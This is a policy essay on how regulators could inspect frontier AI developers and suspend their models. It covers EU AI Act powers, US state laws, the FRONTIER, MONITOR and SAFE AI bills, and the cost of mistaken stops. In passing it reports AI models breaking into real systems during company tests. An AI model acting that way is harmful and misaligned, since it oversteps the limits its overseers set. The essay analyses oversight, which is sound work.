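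Surprise would be more useful for things that leave no reliable record. An inspector could see whether anybody was reading the monitor's warnings, whether a supposedly isolated test machine could load a website, or whether the people at a release meeting had time to discuss the results. Surprise made no detectable difference in the Danish hospital wards, and some AI safety practices may be as hard to fake as the wards' routines. But given notice, a developer could switch on a monitor much faster than a hospital could retrain its nurses.

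### Remote access, resident inspectors and whistleblowers

With continuous remote access, a regulator could make unannounced checks every day without sending anybody. It could choose past test runs at random and demand their logs within the hour. If a developer had altered 2% of its logs after sealing them, a check of 100 would find at least one altered log with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The same formula applies to contaminated vials, but testing a log does not destroy it, so software could check all of them.

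Brundage and colleagues favor having software continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's settings, while people periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Continuous monitoring would suit deployment settings particularly well, because a visitor sees them only on the day of the visit. But a permanent connection into every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. It would also carry data only from the systems the company had connected, so somebody would still have to look for unconnected ones.

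Resident inspectors could observe work unannounced. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site. Its rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The company knows that a resident works on site, but the resident can still turn up unannounced in the control room at three in the morning. At an AI developer, a resident could join a release meeting or ask to see a test while it was running.

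Anthropic has adopted part of this model voluntarily. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The SAFE AI Act, which the next section covers, also provides for embedded evaluators.

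Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted, and that the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. One member of its November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review that member's work. METR took no payment for the assessment.

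The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. The objection about closeness also applies to resident government inspectors. The device inspections that stopped predicting recalls after repeat visits involved far less contact than sharing an office every day. The nuclear commission moves its residents to another site after some years, which would be harder to arrange with only a few AI developers. Frequent visits from a second team that did not know the residents might help, and those visits could be unannounced.

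A whistleblower can reveal what none of these methods would find, such as a test that managers told staff to run on an unlogged machine, or a decision that managers made on a private phone. Employees also know which of the company's hundreds of millions of transcripts are worth reading. But they may see only part of a project, misunderstand it or have a grudge, and a regulator cannot control when a tip arrives. There may also be so few technical staff who understand a frontier model well that managers can guess who talked.

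A tip is less useful when the regulator responds slowly. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, reported the company's falsified data to the FDA in 2005, but the agency did not impose its import alert until September 2008. Paper records and old pills can survive such a delay, but an AI developer could delete a chat history in seconds once it suspected that someone had reported it. Unannounced inspections are therefore most justified just after a credible tip, when the inspectors know which files they need and the company does not yet know that they are looking.

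## Who can already inspect an AI developer, and what has been proposed?

An official can act on a credible tip only with a legal right to see the evidence. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can demand a developer's documents and test its models. For some products, it can also enter a company's European premises without warning. California and New York rely mainly on reports that developers write themselves. Several bills in Congress would send private assessors or government staff into the companies, but none had passed by early December 2026.

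### Document requests and model evaluations in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for the next year the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to compel them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate, starting with requests for documents.

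Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office require the developer of any general-purpose model to provide technical documentation, summaries of the training data, reports on the model and other evidence of compliance. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, alerts it to a systemic risk. The office can appoint panel members to run the tests. The developer must then provide access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, and the office can also ask for source code.

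In the earlier example, the developer of the model released on June 20 had counted 20 crashed cyberattack tests as failures. Officials who requested documents would get the reported score of 18% and, if they thought to ask, perhaps the logs behind it. With an evaluation, they could rerun the 50 tasks, with ten attempts at each. That could reveal a dangerous ability even if the developer had destroyed its logs, but it would not show who approved the release or what that person knew. Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter the developer's building to find out.

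Before demanding access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could settle a misunderstanding quickly, but the developer would also learn what the officials were worried about.

A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a company can be fined solely for refusing a document request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

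Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests, and more detailed ones, than signatories. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

### Entering premises under Article 75a

The power of entry comes from a different part of the Act, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The EU added it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Much of the article resembles the powers of drug inspectors.

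| | FDA inspectors at a US drug plant | AI Office inspectors under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Where they can go | Any factory, warehouse or other establishment that makes, packs or holds drugs for interstate commerce | The company's business premises, land or property in the EU |
| What they can read | Records, files, processes and controls that bear on compliance, with some exclusions such as prices | Books, data and other relevant material in any medium |
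| What they can take | Copies, photographs and samples | Copies and extracts |
| Whom they can question | Staff and managers | Staff, representatives and anyone else subject to the inspection, with the answers recorded |
| What happens if the company obstructs them | The FDA can seek a warrant, and the drugs count as adulterated | National authorities must help, with police if necessary |

The AI Office can also seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. More useful for digital records is its power to order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to judge its compliance. Officials could serve such an order before arriving.

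Article 75a allows surprise inspections, although it does not itself use the word "unannounced". It takes its inspection powers from Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market, and point (d) of that provision expressly covers unannounced on-site inspections. The AI Office must inform the national regulator before it inspects, but it has to tell the company the subject and purpose of the visit only "when conducting" it. The office must also notify the company if it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its inspection powers before opening one. In some countries, it will need a judge's permission before it can inspect.

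More importantly, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect only AI *systems*, the finished products that people use, and only those under its own supervision. In May, while the EU was still negotiating the amendment, Christoph described these as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms. OpenAI's ChatGPT fits the first description because it runs on OpenAI's own models, but a hospital's diagnostic tool that another company built on one of those models does not.

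The article does not let the AI Office enter a developer's premises to check a general-purpose model itself. A developer's duty to test its most capable models for systemic risks applies to the model, and the office enforces that duty with document requests and evaluations. So the EU has a power much like the FDA's, but it does not cover the activity that worries regulators most. The power does cover the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the same amendment postponed those until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

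A system and its model will be hard to separate in practice. Inspectors checking how a company tested its chatbot for compliance might well find records of how it tested the underlying model. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, but the Act also contains the rules on models, so the office could argue that it may use those records in a case about the model. A company would probably object if the chatbot looked like a pretext for the search.

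The power is also more limited for developers based outside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Inspectors could enter a sales or policy office in Dublin, but the people who ran the evaluations and signed off on the release would usually be somewhere else. The text covers records in any medium but doesn't mention records on servers abroad, so a company might dispute whether staff in Dublin had to open files held in California. Mistral has less room for that argument because it is based in Paris.

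Article 75a also allows remote inspections, which would help with distant records but require the company to set up the connection. If a company refused, the AI Office could threaten its access to the European market, much as the FDA can block a foreign drug plant's products.

### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office lacked these powers when it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and its ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed governments. The EU sought access for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. In May, while the two sides were still at odds, the office could only engage informally.

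The new powers might not have ended the dispute. They apply to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, and a developer might argue that it is not offering a model there if it only uses the model internally or shares it with a few partners elsewhere. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have the least power before release, when an inspection could do the most good.

The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that after the powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into real systems. The Commission does not need legal powers to hold such talks, but companies may answer more fully if they know a formal demand could follow.

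The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that it may not wait long to act. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, though none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. However, Christoph points out that the team behind them was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

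### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides the frameworks, release reports and quarterly risk summaries described earlier, it requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

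The law does not let state officials routinely enter a developer's offices, test its models or read its evaluation logs. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework and can demand documents during an investigation, but only after someone suspects a breach. Under SB 53 alone, the state would see the 18% score but have no particular reason to ask about the crashed tests.

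Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on disclosure rather than visits. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws use a revenue test only to define "large" frontier developers, and both define a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident.

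Illinois followed in 2026 with bipartisan legislation that imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier developers. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest framework of its kind in the country.

These laws are part of what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. Someone still has to check whether developers follow those frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

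In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, more than a dozen advocacy groups made a similar complaint about voluntary promises. They wrote that the companies' recent transparency commitments went only as far as the companies allowed, and asked Congress to require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

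### Federal testing and the December 31 deadline

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tests some models before their release. Its predecessor signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The tests are voluntary, so the developer can negotiate what the testers see and for how long. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have established the center in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

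The White House took little interest in frontier risks until Anthropic announced Mythos. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that by December the administration was in effect requiring developers to get its approval before releasing a model.

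This gives officials a good deal of leverage, because a developer that wants to launch soon has a strong reason to answer questions promptly, just as a drug company does while the FDA considers its application. But the developer can answer with a summary instead of providing its logs.

In October 2026, President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the task force had since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

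How much an auditor is allowed to see matters much more than whether a company has hired one, which is easy to check. Auditors' access varied widely even between METR's reviews of Anthropic. Until Congress gives auditors a right of access, their contracts with developers will largely determine how much they see.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, could give the government broader power to inspect developers. Section 705 allows the president to inspect a company's records and premises when needed to administer the Act. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Act to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. His order did not provide for site visits, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

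### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. It has built considerable expertise this way, but it has to accept whatever time and access developers give it.

China has had a form of compulsory inspection since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI services took effect. Regulators can carry out "supervisory inspections", and companies must cooperate by explaining where their training data came from, how they labeled it and how their algorithms work, and by providing technical help. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a company is still developing or using only internally. The rules were written to control what chatbots tell the public at least as much as to prevent catastrophes.

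### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to inspect AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing program for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

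The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act.

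The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. The thresholds for a "very large" one are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have a right to timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking, much like the guarded reading rooms that some researchers have proposed.

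The bill is unclear about how much of this audit the government would see. One clause gives the Commerce Department and the attorney general access to the report only in redacted form. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the department an unredacted copy. The developer has to publish the audit report, so the second clause seems to give the department the full version.

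Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess a company's safety practices. These assessors would have a harder job than the annual auditors, because they would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate as well as whether the developer followed them. The bill defines "adequate" to mean that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which GMP inspectors never have to judge.

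The assessors would have access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to models that the company was using only internally. Any security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the assessors would have to report any significant limit on what they saw. They would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore could not ask for changes before officials read it, as it can when it commissions a review itself.

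The bill's closest equivalent to a for-cause inspection is an "ad hoc" assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, could demand one at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, check that a company had corrected a fault, or follow up a serious incident. The Under Secretary could send the demand to the developer or directly to a licensed assessor.

The second option could preserve some surprise. Suppose an employee reports that managers have been running dangerous tests on an unlogged machine. If the Under Secretary ordered the developer to obtain a new assessment, the managers would know something was wrong. An assessor who already worked in the building could look for the machine during an ordinary visit, without saying why. The bill does not require the assessor to give notice, but it grants access "upon request", so it does not clearly authorize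 unannounced visits either.

Government staff themselves would have no right to enter, but they could read the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request. The five-year retention rule covers only those documents, so a developer could lawfully delete the record of a test that no assessor had examined, unless another rule required keeping it.

A very large developer that denied access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company at the $5 billion threshold would have averaged about $4.6 million a day in revenue over the three years, so the maximum daily penalty for one violation would be about 22% of its daily revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would be about 2%. Drug law is harsher, since a plant that refuses an inspection cannot lawfully sell what it makes.

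The system would also take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would need an assessor within a year of the first suitable licence. Even if the department issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire an assessor, and the first report might come six months after that. The annual audits would begin sooner, one year after enactment.

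The July text would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting, and outside audits or evaluations. It expressly bars states from requiring developers to provide model weights, source code or evaluation results for such a review, so a state could not set up its own inspectorate for frontier models. Bullock called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thought its similar restrictions on state laws made it harmful overall.

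### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The proposals became tougher after the summer's break-ins. Each of the three main bills on offer in early December would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would examine developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 23; still in House committees in September | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports |
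| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Put forward by Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Licensed private assessors | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 | Licensed private assessors, with federal approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Leaves stronger laws in place |

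According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. She was still talking to Obernolte about supporting it.

Schiff wrote in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that the law should require all AI companies to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. This resembles drug approval more than drug inspection, though the regulator would depend on private assessors for much of its evidence.

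The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving the government its own inspectors. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used internally or released. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed around the start of December.

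Testing before internal use would close an important gap, and evaluators already on site, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, would not need to arrive unannounced. Their usefulness would still depend on details such as whether they could open any log without asking, attend release meetings and question staff in private. An evaluator given only a desk and a test account would learn much less than a drug inspector does in a week.

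Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they criticize the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. Training inspectors takes time, but developers released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026, so the systems Congress had in mind might already be obsolete when evaluators arrived.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. So although Anthropic is willing to give METR desks in its offices, it may not support every law that gives outsiders a right to be there.

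None of these bills was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

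## What would a suspension order stop, and what would it cost?

Several bills before Congress would let officials stop a model as well as examine its developer. A suspension order could apply to training, use inside the company, a new release, a service customers already rely on, or weights the developer has published. The benefits and drawbacks of an order depend heavily on which of these it covers.

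| What stops | What the order would prevent | What would remain | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Further gains in ability | Versions the developer has already saved | The developer, whose chips stand idle |
| Internal use | Staff and automated agents working with the model | The stored weights | The developer's research, including research on safety |
| New release | Access for outsiders | Internal use and further training | The developer, which loses sales |
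| Existing service | New requests from customers | Anything customers have already done with it | Customers |
| Published weights | Further downloads from the developer | Every copy that people have downloaded | The developer, for little benefit to anyone |

A pause in training loses little work, because developers save copies of a model as they go and can resume from a recent one. The main cost is idle equipment. If a run used 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each (both figures are invented), a 45-day pause would waste $216 million, or less if the company found other work for the chips. Developers sometimes accept this cost voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models on September 25.

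A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident or the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which all happened during the companies' own tests. Officials would have had to restrict testing or internal use. Compliance with those restrictions is the hardest to check because no customer would notice a violation, so inspectors would need records of the jobs run on the company's chips.

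Stopping a new release is usually less disruptive than stopping an existing service, because nobody depends on the new model yet. OpenAI itself chose to stop a new release with GPT-6.1 Astra. An order issued the day before a developer publishes a model's weights is far more effective than one issued the day after, because nobody can recall published weights.

### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

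Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue.

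A licensed private assessor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary then considers a suspension order but need not issue one. Only very large developers have to hire these assessors, so the secretary would need another way to learn of a danger at a smaller company, such as an incident report.

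The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The order must describe what creates the risk, what the developer must stop and what would lead the secretary to lift it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how.

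An order takes effect as soon as officials serve it. Suppose they serve one on March 1 and the developer uses all the time it has to ask for a hearing:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect. |
| March 4 | The secretary must have sent Congress a copy. |
| March 11 | The developer's right to request an expedited hearing runs out. |
| April 10 | The secretary must have held the hearing and decided. |
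| April 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it. |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it. |

At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the secretary relied on. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. To get a permanent injunction against a drug maker, the government must meet a clearer standard by showing that its case is more likely true than not.

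A final order requires a written finding that states the supporting facts. The secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding every time. A final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force, so if the provisional order lapses first, the case is over unless the facts change materially.

The order would also cover any version the developer made by fine-tuning the suspended model, compressing it or merging it with another. It would apply to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a company could train a smaller model to imitate the suspended one and sell that instead. The rule could cover many later models, since a developer may use one model to write training material for the next.

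The rule on derived models does not automatically cover an imitation that the company finished before the order arrived, although the secretary can add that model by name. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so a stranger who downloaded the weights months earlier could keep using them.

Violating a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for denying an assessor access. That is more than twice the average daily revenue of a company at the bill's $5 billion threshold. People who willfully break an order, or direct others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

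Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but they could not otherwise review it until a final order had replaced it. In the example, the developer might have to wait until mid-April. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The final order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, a test that gives the secretary considerable room for judgment.

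### Why a bad process would not be enough

Under the 1962 adulteration clause, a court can order a company that breaks GMP to stop production even if its pills are harmless. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for suspending models. In the earlier example, the developer of the model released on June 20 had counted 20 crashed tests as failures. The developer might be fined for breaking its own framework, but the secretary could not suspend the model for that reason alone, because the crashed tests would show only that nobody knew how dangerous the model was.

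The power to suspend a model may be broader than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, under a definition much like the one in California's SB 53. On a literal reading, the secretary could suspend any model that presents such a risk today, even if the disaster is unlikely and years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly, since Congress would presumably have included the word "imminent" for a reason.

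A high bar for suspension makes sense for an existing service, because a suspension can do much more damage than a fine and many faults in a process are harmless. It makes less sense for a new release, because a developer's poor records would make it harder for officials to prove that its model was dangerous. Congress could instead let officials hold a release briefly if required tests were missing or invalid, or if the company refused to show inspectors the results. The developer could end the hold by supplying valid results.

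The July text may change, although LegiScan still listed the introduced version as the latest in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on containing models. This could make an unsealed test environment a violation in itself, but the secretary could suspend a model for that violation only if Congress also changed section 8.

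Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so it could let a state set up a licensing system and refuse a licence. The July text forbids this. The revision would not give federal officials a similar power, because it sets no binding federal safety standards that a model could breach.

### Other powers to halt a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the AI Office require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph explains that the office can act on either noncompliance or a serious systemic risk. This makes Article 93 closer to GMP than the FRONTIER Act is. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed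 €9 billion.

Article 93 concerns access to the European market, so it is much better suited to stopping sales of a model in Europe than to stopping a training run in California. A developer that withdrew its model from the EU could still sell it elsewhere.

US Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes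 the bill as a response to the "unprecedented" Hugging Face incident.

The technical duty would be useful whichever agency gave the orders, because a company cannot obey an order to stop a model unless it can find every running copy. Officials could test the company's ability to do so with an unannounced drill on a copy that serves no customers. But the shutdown power might conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make its section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8.

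Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can proceed with a model unless officials intervene, while the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act makes the developer wait for approval. Waiting takes nothing away from existing customers, but it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and requiring a licence for release would not by itself stop the developer from using the model internally.

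The SAFE AI Act would allow orders to halt models. If failure to meet one of its safety standards were enough for an order, officials could stop a model without proving that a catastrophe was near, much as drug officials can act on a breach of good manufacturing practice.

Some plaintiffs are already trying to restrict AI development without waiting for new laws. Lau and colleagues report that Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology.

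Lawsuits under laws that apply to every kind of business could probably continue even if the July FRONTIER Act passed, because Section 8 restricts only federal officials and the bill preserves generally applicable state laws. But a judge who ordered a halt would have to decide what counts as a new model and which safeguards were sufficient, without the technical staff that the FDA brings to a drug case. The judge might need an independent expert, like the one Ranbaxy had to hire under its consent decree.

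Companies that slow down together can also be sued. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow development, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against both companies, as well as Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the four had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A government order would reduce this risk, because a company could obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

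### How many stops would be mistaken?

Inspectors would sometimes flag a model that was not dangerous. How often this happened would depend on how rare dangerous models are and how good the inspectors are. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 models, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. They flag 14 of the dangerous models (70%) and 98 of the other 980 (10%). If officials stop all 112 flagged models, only 14 of those stops, or one in eight, are justified. The inspectors also miss six dangerous models.

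In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those that inspectors flag, and *f* is the share of harmless models that they flag by mistake, then the number of mistaken stops for each justified one is

(1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *d*).

The ratio of mistaken to justified stops here is 0.98 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.70), or 7. Stopping every flagged model is therefore worthwhile only if the harm averted by a justified stop, minus that stop's own cost, is more than seven times the cost of a mistaken one.

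| Change to the example | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Share of stops that are justified | Mistaken stops per justified one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | 98 | 12.5% | 7 |
| Inspectors wrongly flag 2% of harmless models, not 10% | 14 of 20 | about 20 | 42% | 1.4 |
| Only 0.2% of models are dangerous | 1.4 of 2 | about 100 | 1.4% | 71 |
| A second, independent check must also flag the model | 9.8 of 20 | 9.8 | 50% | 1 |

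Requiring a second check to confirm the first warning would make a suspension much more likely to be justified, but officials would then miss about half the dangerous models. The benefit would also be smaller if both teams used similar tests and made the same mistakes. One compromise is a short hold after the first warning, with a longer suspension only if the second check confirms it.

If each stop costs $500 million, eight stops cost $4 billion, so the one justified stop has to prevent at least $4 billion in expected harm. Stopping a model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage prevents an expected $5 billion, which is more than the eight stops cost. If the chance were 2%, the expected harm prevented would be $2 billion and the policy would lose money. The FRONTIER Act's financial threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion. Preventing a loss of that size, even one that was certain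 to happen, would justify eight stops only if each cost less than $125 million.

The cost of each stop therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the inspections, and officials have more control over it. Section 8 lets the secretary restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow the model to run with specified safeguards. A partial order could let a model capable of cyberattacks keep answering ordinary questions but bar it from running programs on other people's computers. If each partial order costs $50 million and prevents 80% of the harm, eight orders cost $400 million. The benefits then exceed the cost if the one justified order addresses an expected harm above $500 million.

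### Customers and older models

When drug plants closed, patients faced shortages partly because other manufacturers could not quickly add sterile production lines. An AI developer that has to stop one model can run an earlier one in the same data centers. This makes a long shortage much less likely, although customers who needed the newer model's abilities would lose them.

A suspended company's customers could have trouble switching to a competitor. If the company had handled 40% of all requests and the others could handle 15% more than they do now, they could take on only 9% of the total, less than a quarter of the suspended company's share. Customers who had built software around the suspended model would also need to test that software with the replacement, which might follow instructions differently or make new mistakes.

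Regulators could prepare for this by requiring each large developer to keep an older model ready to run, with its safety filters, and to practice switching to it. Hospitals and operators of critical systems would need their own plans. But the older model might have the same fault, for instance if the developer had trained both in the same flawed environments, so officials would have to check it before telling everyone to switch.

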